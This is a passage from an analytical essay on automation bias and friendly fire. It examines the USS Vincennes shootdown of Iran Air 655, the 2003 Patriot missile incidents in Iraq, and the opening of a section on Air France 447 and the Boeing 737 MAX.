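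The F-14 label also weakened the evidence against it. The lack of radar signals from the aircraft should have counted as evidence that it was not a fighter, but an F-14 can fly with its radar off. Rogers still gave the missing signals some weight and held fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away.

The aircraft's silence on the radio was weak evidence that it was hostile. The Navy's briefing for ships arriving in the Gulf had told crews that neither Iranian military aircraft nor airliners would answer on the military distress frequency. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to listen to the civil distress frequency. Even if the pilot heard a warning, he might not have realised it was for him, since the warnings did not clearly identify which aircraft they were addressing.

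### Where the crew could see the altitude

The Aegis system had the aircraft's correct altitude throughout, but the displays that the senior officers shared could not show it in real time. These four screens in the ship's command centre, each 42 inches square, showed a flat map of tracks with their courses, speeds and labels. The officers could therefore see an "F-14" label beside the track on these screens, but not that the aircraft was climbing steadily.

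To find the altitude, someone had to select the track at a console and read a small text display called the character read-out. The air warfare officer had one directly in front of him. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and endorsed the report, wrote that a quick look at it would have shown an increasing altitude. The officer still told Rogers that the aircraft was descending. He told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", and that he had no reason to doubt the people who reported to him. Rogers kept his own display on the boats, which he considered the more immediate threat.

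The radio recordings show that the aircraft's altitude was not hard to find. Between 10:19 and 10:22, two of the ship's operators issued warnings to the aircraft on separate frequencies, giving its altitude as 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and then 10,000 feet, in line with the Aegis data. An officer following both frequencies would have heard that the aircraft was climbing.

### Two explanations for the reported descent

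According to Fogarty's timeline, Rogers received correct altitudes until about 10:23:45, 20 seconds before he turned the key. The false altitudes came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, who called out updates whenever there was a gap on the circuit and was eventually shouting.

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the mismatch. They proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. The coordinator was sure a fighter was attacking, and attacking aircraft often descend, so he perceived a descent.

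Some evidence supports this explanation. His own display would have shown the altitude rising, and the crew was making other mistakes under stress. One operator pressed the same button more than 20 times while a colleague failed to complete the step that would have made it work. But the two specialists reached Bahrain after the hearings had closed, and their explanation is hard to test because it would fit almost any misreading that suggested an attack.

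Fogarty also suggested that the coordinator may have confused range with altitude, or called out only ranges, which listeners took for altitudes. As the airliner approached, "fifteen, twelve, ten" would have been a correct series of ranges in miles, but anyone expecting altitudes in thousands of feet would have heard a rapid descent. This misunderstanding could have happened without any unconscious distortion.

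The other account starts with a change of track number. Aegis first gave the airliner the number 4474. USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles from Vincennes, reported the same aircraft over the shared data link as 4131. The system on Vincennes correctly matched the two tracks and adopted 4131, but Dotterway explains that it did not alert the operators. Another American ship then happened to give 4474 to a Navy A-6 attack aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away, and a British ship relayed that track to the link.

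In Dotterway's account, Rogers asked "What is 4474 doing?" when the airliner was about 20 miles away. An operator typed the number instead of selecting the symbol on the screen. The system returned the correct data for 4474, but that was the A-6, which was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots, not the airliner. Cox tells much the same story as established fact, but *The Vicennes incident*, an article from a little over five years after the event, treats it as "one possible explanation".

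The tapes support this account. At 10:22 an operator selected track 4474 for five seconds, and its data showed a range of 110 miles, an altitude of 11,900 feet and a speed of 448 knots. Two crew members later recalled the airliner's speed as 445 and 450 knots respectively, though it never exceeded about 385. Scenario fulfilment could explain why they remembered too high a speed, but not why both figures were so close to the A-6's 448 knots.

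Fogarty concluded in his report that no track-number crossover had occurred, because no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 at the same time. This finding does not rule out the account in which someone typed the old number, 4474.

Other evidence counts more heavily against this explanation. The coordinator remembered that the track number had changed while the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away, so he is unlikely to have looked up the old one. Track 4474 also dropped out of the system 40 seconds after the operator selected it, by about 10:23:45 at the latest, which is when the false altitudes began to reach Rogers on Fogarty's timing. Fogarty's timeline does not include the question, which comes from interviews that Rogers gave Dotterway years later, when he had an obvious interest in an explanation that did not blame his crew.

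Dotterway's statistics add less than they appear to. She plotted the altitudes that the crew recalled and found a moderate downward trend over time (a correlation of −0.49). She then removed the recollections that agreed with the airliner's real climb, along with two that fitted neither pattern, and the correlation strengthened to −0.84. That increase is to be expected, because she had removed the points that showed a climb.

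Her analysis also treats each recollection as a separate observation, although several of the recalled altitudes were at or very close to 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced one of them to 33 seconds after impact, when the wreckage was falling through that altitude. Another witness said he had heard the figure after the shot. Later that day the ship reported that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet, descending, at 445 knots. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. He was probably repeating the ship's report, since 445 knots is 512 miles an hour.

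The two explanations are compatible. Looking up track 4474 at 10:22 may have led the crew to think Flight 655 was descending, and their expectation of an attack may have sustained that belief after the A-6 had left the system. The evidence for the effect of expectation is stronger, because the false reports continued when there was no longer a descending aircraft under that number.

### When four reports are one

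Crowe, who also endorsed the report, noted that three other people on watch had supported the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, but that it was not clear whether they had reached that belief independently. Rogers would have had much more reason to believe them if they had.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that before any report of a descent the odds that the aircraft is hostile are 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. Suppose also that a report of a descent is three times as likely if the aircraft is hostile as if it is harmless. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by three:

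- Four independent reports: 1/10 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 8.1, or odds of 8.1 to 1. The probability that the aircraft is hostile is 8.1/9.1, about 89%.
- One report and three repetitions of it: 1/10 × 3 = 0.3, or odds of 3 to 10. The probability is 3/13, about 23%.

The aircraft is very probably hostile in the first case and probably harmless in the second. Rogers would have heard the same thing in both cases, and could have told the cases apart only by asking each person whether they had seen the altitude on a display or heard it on the circuit.

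The starting odds also matter. If they are even, four independent reports raise the probability to 99%, while one repeated report raises it to 75%. The crew had some reason to start with a high probability. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region challenged aircraft 150 times, including 125 challenges to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. But a military aircraft is not necessarily an attacker, and the crews chose which aircraft to challenge, so the challenges did not represent all air traffic. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single control centre in the area in one week that July.

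### Whether this was automation bias

The crew's error about altitude was close to the opposite of automation bias. The officers relied on mistaken reports from people instead of the automated system's correct data. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if the system's data had been his only source of tactical information.

The altitude data on the tapes are almost certainly sound, because the crew of Sides also saw the aircraft climbing and answering in Mode III, and the recorded warnings from Vincennes match the tapes. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that some people in Washington suspected at the time that the Navy was blaming its sailors to protect an expensive system. Their suspicion was reasonable, because the Navy's own laboratory analysed the tapes.

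The evidence does more to clear the Aegis sensors than the system's design. Fogarty found that Aegis had "functioned as designed", but the large screens did not show altitude, the query window did not follow the aircraft and, if Dotterway is right, the system changed track numbers without alerting operators. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider adding altitude to the large screens and making the query window follow the selected track. He also asked for research on combat stress, which the Navy later funded.

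The supervisor's handling of the IFF reply is a better candidate for automation bias. He accepted a reading on a panel and announced a possible F-14, although the main system held only a Mode III reply for the same track. This can be called a commission error, but he had also checked the flight list, and the panel did not show that its window was still over the airfield. Training on how the window worked would probably have helped him more than a general warning against trusting machines.

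The typed "F-14" tag makes it harder to separate trust in machines from trust in people. Once the tag was on the large screens, it looked like any other information there, and Crist described its entry into the system as "a positive, authoritative identification". Anyone who believed the screen was relying on a colleague's interpretation of one brief signal. The testimony does not show how many of the crew relied on the tag and how many on the spoken announcement.

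The air warfare officer's failure to look at his display resembles automation complacency, except that he trusted colleagues rather than a machine. Crowe defended such reliance, arguing that nobody can double-check every piece of data in battle. That is true of most reports, but the sudden claim that the aircraft had begun to descend, made as the captain was deciding whether to fire, was the one most worth checking on the display. Crowe recommended that a senior officer confirm such reports in future.

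### The captain of USS Sides

USS Sides was tracking the same aircraft with less sophisticated equipment. Two of its operators judged from the IFF code and altitude that the aircraft was a regular civil flight. They remembered telling the officer in charge of the watch, who did not remember being told.

The frigate's captain, Commander David Carlson, noticed that the aircraft was at 11,000 feet. He had ordered his crew to point a missile radar at it, which a fighter pilot would probably have detected and reacted to, but the aircraft did not react. According to Cox, Carlson decided that it was an airliner but did not transmit his assessment because he assumed that the Aegis ship had better information than he did.

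It is unclear how firmly he had reached that conclusion before the missiles were launched. Fogarty recorded only that he considered the aircraft no threat, partly because its course would not bring it close to Sides. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, he put the evidence together after the airliner had been hit, and his specialists identified its civil code at almost the moment of launch.

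If Cox is right, Carlson's silence is the clearest case of deference to automation in the incident. He had gathered evidence that pointed to the right answer, but he set it aside because he believed Vincennes had a better system. He was right about the system, but he had heard the crew's conclusion that the aircraft was an F-14, and the quality of the radar did not guarantee that the conclusion was correct. Rank may also have played a part, since a senior officer had just placed Sides under Rogers's tactical control.

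A message from Carlson would have been valuable because it would have come from a different ship with its own sensors. Suppose, in the example above, that an independent report of an airliner favours "harmless" by 3 to 1. If the four reports of a descent had a single source, his message would cancel them and return the probability that the aircraft was hostile to 9%. If Rogers wrongly counted them as independent, the probability would fall only from 89% to 73%. Even a correct outside report might not have persuaded a captain who thought that four people had checked the altitude.

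### Whether the errors decided the outcome

Crowe argued that the mistakes on Vincennes were not critical. Without the F-14 identification, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. An attacker could use a civil code and fly in an airline corridor. Crowe wrote that an aircraft nine miles away could still have attacked the ship, even from the true altitude of more than 13,000 feet. He thought a correct altitude report would probably not have settled the matter with so little time left.

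The endorsements disagree on this. Crist thought Rogers had made the correct decision on the facts he had, but also wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty, who likewise found no culpable conduct, called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent.

Rogers's behaviour suggests that evidence mattered to him. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but chose to wait because the aircraft was not emitting a radar signal expected of a fighter. By the time he fired, it was much closer and his advisers were telling him that it was descending. The distance alone might have been enough to make him fire, because he believed that his defences would become less effective inside 10 miles. Nobody can now separate the two influences, but since he had already waited because of a missing signal, he seems unlikely to have ignored a report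 that the aircraft was climbing.

The rules of engagement also count against Crowe's argument. They required positive identification before a crew declared an aircraft hostile and fired, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. Without the false IFF reply and the false descent, the main signs of hostile intent were a course towards the ship and radio silence. An airliner flying that route to Dubai could easily have shown both.

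Other critics thought that the decisive mistakes came earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* reports that Carlson later wrote that Vincennes had a reputation for aggression and the nickname "Robo Cruiser". According to Cox, Rogers headed back towards the gunboats at full speed and entered Iranian waters without the regional commander's knowledge. If Rogers had kept his distance, he might have avoided the gun battle and been able to pay more attention to the approaching aircraft. Carlson was defending his own judgement as well as criticising Rogers's, but Fogarty confirms that the ship entered Iranian waters during the fight.

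Crowe's argument depends mainly on the label the airliner received as it left the runway. Every aircraft from Iran was initially labeled an assumed enemy, so Crowe could argue that Rogers was entitled to suspect this one until someone proved otherwise, and that "the proof never came". Crist approved the decision to fire, but in the same endorsement he promised to correct the instruction that applied this label to all aircraft from Iran.

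## The Patriot friendly-fire incidents in Iraq, 2003

In the Patriot shootdowns of the 2003 Iraq war, the error started in the machine, whereas the crew of the Vincennes had misreported an altitude that their computer had right. US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Both times, the crews' screens had shown an incoming missile. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 attacked a Patriot battery whose radar was tracking it.

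Less evidence is available than for Flight 655. The Army's full inquiry reports are classified, and *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reports that none of the electronic data recorders were working in the battalion that shot down the F/A-18. Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had travelled with that battalion but left before the shootdown, so he relied on unnamed sources for it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account of how the missiles came to be launched. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, led the Army Research Laboratory's study of the incidents.

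### How a Patriot battery classifies a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station with two soldiers inside. The radar tracks an object, and the computer compares its flight with stored profiles and displays a symbol for what it might be, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the computer also treats the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of a hostile missile. A crew that sees a missile symbol and then gets no reply to an IFF query may therefore be counting the same missing reply as evidence twice.

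Operators can open another display that shows whether the object is flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. They report to a battalion command centre, where an officer called the tactical director oversees several batteries.

In both of Patriot's modes, the computer detects and classifies the object, and the soldiers should add what they know from outside the system, such as which aircraft are due to return. In semi-automatic mode, a soldier must approve the launch, while in automatic mode the system launches unless a soldier vetoes it. In either mode, the crew can abort the missile in flight.

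Hawley learned from one of the manufacturer's engineers that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a short-lived American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more cluttered airspace, where misidentification is much more likely. The Army at first told units not to use automatic mode, but changed this in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complicated for a person to take part in every step. Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode is almost all or nothing. Once it is on, operators have few "decision leverage points", meaning places where they can influence an engagement as it develops.

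Patriot's role in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of independent advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, the system had no assigned role against aircraft, though a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. So neither shootdown began with a decision to attack an aircraft.

### The Tornado, 23 March

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Tornado with the serial number ZG710 was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The pilot had just begun to descend and was at about 17,900 feet when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft and killed both crew.

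The battery had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado descended, the computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming directly at the battery. The stored criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The crew's IFF query got no reply. They fired on their own authority, since the rules of engagement allowed a battery to defend itself.

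Both the aircraft and the Patriot battery had IFF problems. The aircraft's encrypted Mode 4 equipment had a fault that the airmen didn't know about, probably a power supply failure. Ground staff had tested the equipment successfully before the engines started, but the RAF's board of inquiry found no firm evidence that it had answered any query during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but the battery did not have the Mode 1 codes loaded. The board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely. Loading them might not have prevented it, because a power failure could have disabled the aircraft's Mode 1 as well.

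The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on the way from the United States, and could contact battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a better view of the surrounding airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis on the accident, McCarthy (2013) points out that the crew had no means of identification other than Mode 4, which failed.

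Sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds. The Ministry's figure is better supported, because the RAF's board had witness statements from American personnel. Hawley mentions his figure only in passing, in a sentence about ballistic missiles, and the computer had not classified the Tornado as one. FlightGlobal reports less than a minute, and adds that the operators were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had engaged a real Iraqi ballistic missile the day before.

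Many careful crews would probably have fired on this evidence, but there were reasons to doubt that the target was an anti-radiation missile. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reports that no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. Anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft, so a real one was unlikely. The board also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting is dangerous if the missile is real, and the Army had trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

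The Ministry of Defence did not publish what speed the crew's equipment showed for the track, or whether anyone looked at it. Without that information, nobody can confidently call the launch a commission error. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules of engagement. That conclusion does not show that the rules were sound, and the British board listed those rules among the contributory factors.

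### The F-16, 24 March

The next day, a US Air Force F-16 pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the aircraft about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf. The missile damaged the radar, but nobody on the ground was hurt, according to the Central Command statement in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*.

The military released very little about this incident and did not disclose how the battery had classified the F-16, whether IFF was working, what links the battery had to other units or how long its crew had been tracking the aircraft. It is also unclear whether the battery was about to fire. The Los Angeles Times describes the lock as preparation for a launch, but Patriot radars also locked on to allied aircraft that the batteries did not shoot at. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes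 the analyst Benjamin Lambeth's account of pilots who had to manoeuvre hard and call radar aircraft for help to break a Patriot's lock.

StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reports that the battery's crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, no operator was present to show automation bias. But the article gives no source, and the mortar fire may be a garbled detail. Riggs, who was at the battery, told CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* that when the missile struck, the people there thought they were under Iraqi mortar attack.

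The F-16 pilot also decided to fire with data missing. He had a warning that a radar was targeting him, and he believed the radar belonged to an enemy missile system. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot "did the right thing". The soldiers who shot down the Tornado could be defended in much the same way, because they too had a warning of attack, no sign that the target was friendly and very little time.

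### The F/A-18, 2 April

Just after midnight on 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk after a mission over central Iraq. Near Karbala, a Patriot battery fired two missiles at what it identified as an Iraqi ballistic missile. The Patriot missiles destroyed one of the F/A-18s and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Central Command published a summary of its investigation 20 months later. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a battery identified White's aircraft as an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion command centre, which designated it a missile track. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front line, also detected a missile and concluded that it was itself the target. The two reports made the soldiers at all three sites "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the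 same hostile missile", and the command centre ordered the launch.

The investigators' summary does not explain how three groups of people could all mistake an aircraft for a much faster missile. Hawley writes that there was no missile and that the Army later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, gives a more specific cause. When Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile trajectories, which soldiers called ghost tracks. A radar calculates distance from the time its own pulse takes to return. If it processes another radar's pulse as its own, it calculates the distance to an object that isn't there, and a series of these errors can look like a descending missile.

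In Hawley's version, the interceptor switched on its seeker as it neared the supposed missile, found nothing, and homed in on White's aircraft nearby. Central Command's summary implies instead that the batteries had classified the aircraft as a missile. The public evidence does not settle which account is correct. The difference matters for IFF because a transponder can identify a misclassified aircraft, but it cannot correct a false missile track that has no aircraft behind it.

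### Three reports of one false missile

The crew of Echo, the battery that fired, had good reason to distrust missile symbols. According to Military.com's *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), which quotes Riggs, ghost tracks had appeared on Patriot screens hundreds of times before and during the invasion. Soldiers tried to check them with other batteries by mobile phone, but the phones often did not work. Riggs had seen a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the battalion's operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!" when the screens showed a Navy F/A-18 as a missile.

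This track looked more credible than the earlier ones. Riggs's sources told him that it did not resemble any false track the crew had seen. The symbol indicated that several batteries were tracking the missile, and the computer had calculated a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on Echo's own position. The command centre confirmed the track.

But if interference between radars following the same aircraft caused the false tracks, these reports were not independent. The conditions that produced a false track at one battery could easily produce one at another. An additional radar then seemed to corroborate the track while also adding interference. The command centre's confirmation added little, since it relied on the same radars.

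Suppose, for illustration, that after the first battery's report a real missile and a false track are equally likely, and that a second battery would detect a real missile 90% of the time. If false tracks at the two batteries are independent, the second might show one by coincidence 1% of the time. A report from the second battery then raises the probability of a real missile to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.01), or about 99%. If interference that causes a false track at one battery also causes one at the other 60% of the time, the same report raises the probability only to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.60), or 60%.

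Asking each person where their information came from, as Captain Rogers could have done on Vincennes, would not have helped, because each crew had seen a missile track on its own equipment. To discount their agreement, the crews would have had to know that neighbouring radars could create the same false track. A Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the invasion, but nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, according to an internal report that the Army posted online by mistake.

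### Who decided to fire

According to the summary, the command centre ordered two missiles launched, but Hawley gives a different account. After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot units had begun keeping their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. The system could then track and classify a missile but not fire at it, which gave commanders time for a second look. When the false missile appeared, the tactical director ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

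If Hawley is right, nobody made the engagement decision. Someone gave an order that the log could have recorded as human approval, but that person did not mean it as approval to fire. Riggs's unnamed sources had told him much the same 13 years earlier, saying that an officer in the command centre ordered Echo's launchers into operation and that this set off an automatic launch. That agreement makes Hawley's version the more convincing of the two, though Riggs's sources and Hawley may both have drawn on the Army's inquiry. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the investigation also found violations of standard launch procedures but gave no details.

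The standby arrangement was a sensible precaution with a serious flaw. Humans made the decision to engage through a command that normally meant something else, and the arrangement worked only if everyone remembered which mode the batteries were in. The Army later replaced it with a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to an engagement.

The track data would have shown the crew whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft, but according to Riggs the interceptors had launched before anyone could check. About 100 miles to the south, another battery, Alpha, also had orders to launch when its screen began showing the second F/A-18 as a missile. Its officers waited and examined the flight data, and the aircraft survived. Alpha was further from the front, had more time, and wasn't at the predicted point of impact.

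An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed he had enough evidence to abort the interceptors in flight and had not done so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. Alpha's experience partly supports the board's view, since the flight data apparently looked wrong to someone who had time to read it. But the tactical director thought he had only readied the launchers, and when they fired he had a few seconds to work out why. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

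### What the 18 percent counts

Hawley reports that friendly fire made up 18% of Patriot engagements in the war. This figure counts only the 11 engagements in which US units fired, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against allied aircraft. It excludes the F-16 incident, because the battery did not fire, and every false track on which a crew held fire. *Machine Failing* gives 25% because it counts the F-16 incident as a third case of friendly fire in 12 engagements.

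The percentage is a poor measure of the danger to pilots. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down two aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 sorties. The percentage also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. With 90 Iraqi missiles instead of nine and the same two mistakes, the rate would have been 2/92, or about 2%, although the system and its crews would have been no better at recognising aircraft.

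The figure also doesn't show how much of the problem came from automation. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, reports that friendly fire caused 17% of US casualties in the main combat phase of the same war, and uses ground attacks as well as a Patriot case to argue that the person pulling the trigger can also make mistakes. The two percentages are close, but one is a share of engagements and the other a share of casualties, so they can't show whether Patriot was better or worse than soldiers with simpler weapons.

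### The Defense Science Board's findings

The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It was confident in eight of the nine interceptions and considered the ninth probable. It warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of friendly fire, but it identified failures in three areas.

The board found that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly". It was not surprised, because training exercises had shown the same weakness, but it was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. With some 60 Patriot units watching 41,000 sorties, batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure was likely to occur at least once.

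The board also found that Patriot, Aegis ships and radar aircraft did not share information as many people assumed. The communication links and the ability to correlate tracks from different sensors were "simply not there". A battery could be almost alone on the battlefield. Its closest connection was to battalion headquarters, and even that link was sometimes weak. This finding closely fits the Tornado case but fits the F/A-18 case less well, because there the units were in contact and shared wrong information. Better links would have helped White only if they had brought in data from other kinds of sensor or a report that friendly aircraft were in the same place.

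The remaining failure was in how the Army operated the system. The protocol was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board accepted that this would be necessary in a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1.

That ratio makes even a very accurate classifier unreliable. If Patriot had recognised all nine real missiles and mistaken only one sortie in 2,000 for a missile, it would have produced about 20 false missile tracks, and fewer than a third of its missile symbols would have been correct. The true proportion may have been lower, given the hundreds of ghost tracks, although CBS News reports that the computers usually corrected these automatically. An operator trained to trust a missile symbol was following a rule suited to a war with more missiles relative to aircraft. The board recommended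 more operator control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

### Hawley's account of lost control

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, head of the Army's air defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory to look into what he called a "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation" among Patriot crews. Hawley's team agreed that crews had relied on the system too much, but attributed this to the people who had designed and tested the system and taught crews to use it.

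In Hawley's account, designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators, paying little attention to what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Operational tests showed that the system sometimes misclassified tracks. CBS News reports that in one exercise a Patriot with simulated missiles would have shot down four F-16s flying in formation. But information about such errors did not reach operators' training. After Patriot's apparent success in 1991, the Army became more confident in automatic mode, shortened the training and put less experienced people in important positions. Instructors drilled crews in routines and gave them little practice with ambiguous tracks.

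In this account, operators in 2003 were supervising a system whose mistakes they had not learned to recognise. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley calls the main problem a "loss of effective control". Effective control means that operators make the final decision, with enough information about the situation and the expertise to understand it. He argues that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever its settings.

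Hawley also blames automation bias, in the sense of over-reliance, but his argument about control does not depend on it, because even an alert and sceptical operator can lose control of a system that offers no good place to intervene. The F/A-18 launch is the best example. The commanders had doubted the automation enough to put the launchers on standby. The tactical director apparently still wanted to prepare before firing, but automatic mode had no separate step for that.

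The evidence for uncritical trust is weaker. Vane had not asked for another analysis of the incidents, so Hawley's team set out a general model of how the Army had got into this position and did not record what each operator looked at. Riggs, who lived with the battalion before the F/A-18 incident, describes people who were worried about their equipment. The battalion's commander confronted a Raytheon representative about the false tracks and demanded, "Tell me what's wrong!" The day after White's death, Echo's screens showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers did not trust the system and held back. The shootdown may have made them more cautious, but Alpha's officers had also waited, before they could have known about it.

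Hawley had warned of such accidents in an unpublished 1992 paper, which counts in his favour because hindsight could not have influenced the warning. But it also meant he had an explanation ready when the accidents happened, and correctly predicting that crews would make this kind of mistake does not establish why a particular crew made it.

### Testing the rival explanations

Faulty IFF is the strongest alternative explanation for the Tornado shootdown. The RAF's board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification and the launch, so a working transponder would have saved the aircraft however much the crew trusted the computer. This is compatible with Hawley's account, because transponders fail regularly and a system that may fire at an aircraft that doesn't reply needs some other protection. Faulty IFF explains much less about the F/A-18 shootdown, and nothing if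 the missile track was a ghost. *Machine Failing* describes IFF problems as central to the friendly-fire incidents, but this overstates their role in the F/A-18 case, which it also attributes to ghost tracks.

The military overestimated part of the missile threat. The Tornado met the Patriot system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile because those criteria were not limited to the weapons Iraq had. The British board thought the criteria should have been much narrower, in which case the Patriot crew might never have seen a missile symbol. The broad criteria were as much a cause of the accident as the broken transponder, and the crew could not have fixed them by being more vigilant.

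Iraq was, however, firing ballistic missiles. Before the invasion, intelligence officers had also told Echo's battalion to expect heavy attacks with chemical warheads in the Karbala Gap, where White died. Soldiers who expected such an attack had reason to fear holding fire more than firing by mistake. That fear could explain why the tactical director wanted the launchers ready, but not why readying them was enough to cause a launch.

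The number of Patriot batteries probably contributed to the F/A-18 shootdown. There were up to 62 Patriot units in the region, including those of four allied countries, and Iraq fired nine missiles at the areas they defended. Fewer radars would have meant less interference and fewer crews who could make a mistake, but would have left some troops less protected. Removing Patriots might not have been enough, though, because according to the Arms Control Association, an Army report suggested that signals from the large amount of electronic equipment on the battlefield may have contributed to the shootdown. Crowding does not explain the Tornado shootdown, because *Machine Failing* finds that ghost tracks played no part in it.

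Inexperience is harder to separate from Hawley's account because his account includes it. According to Hawley, the Army's inquiry concluded that the crews' training fell well short of what such a lethal weapon required. Yet the RAF's board described the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, and Echo's brigade commander had called it "a great battery". These judgements could all be true if the crews were good at what the Army had taught them. The crew that shot down the Tornado had learned to recognise generic threats, not to identify false alarms, so another year of the same training might have made them faster without making them more sceptical. More experience would probably have helped the tactical director, who needed to remember how standby and automatic mode worked together.

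Later evidence suggests that the problem was not limited to the 2003 crews. The Army changed the software and the chain of approval and taught operators to question classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Friendly fire occurred in Kuwait again on 1 March 2026, US time, when Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, whose crews all survived, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Early reports disagreed about the weapon. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* says a Patriot was more likely responsible but notes that anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18.

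## Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX: faulty sensors in the cockpit

The battalion that shot down Lieutenant White's F/A-18 had no working data recorders, so nobody can replay what its crews saw. Airliners carry recorders that usually survive a crash, from which investigators can reconstruct the cockpit displays almost second by second. Three airline accidents therefore show in much more detail how people act on faulty sensor data. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked three speed sensors at nearly the same time. On each of two Boeing 737 MAX flights, in 2018 and 2019, one faulty sensor set off several warnings that seemed to come from different faults.

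All three accidents involved the angle of attack, the angle at which the oncoming air meets the wing. If this angle becomes too steep, the wing loses much of its lift and the aircraft stalls, even if the engines are running normally. To recover, the pilot lowers the nose.

### Three speed probes in one cloud

Flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people aboard, was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet on the night of 1 June 2009. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots in the cockpit. The main source for what followed is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigation agency.

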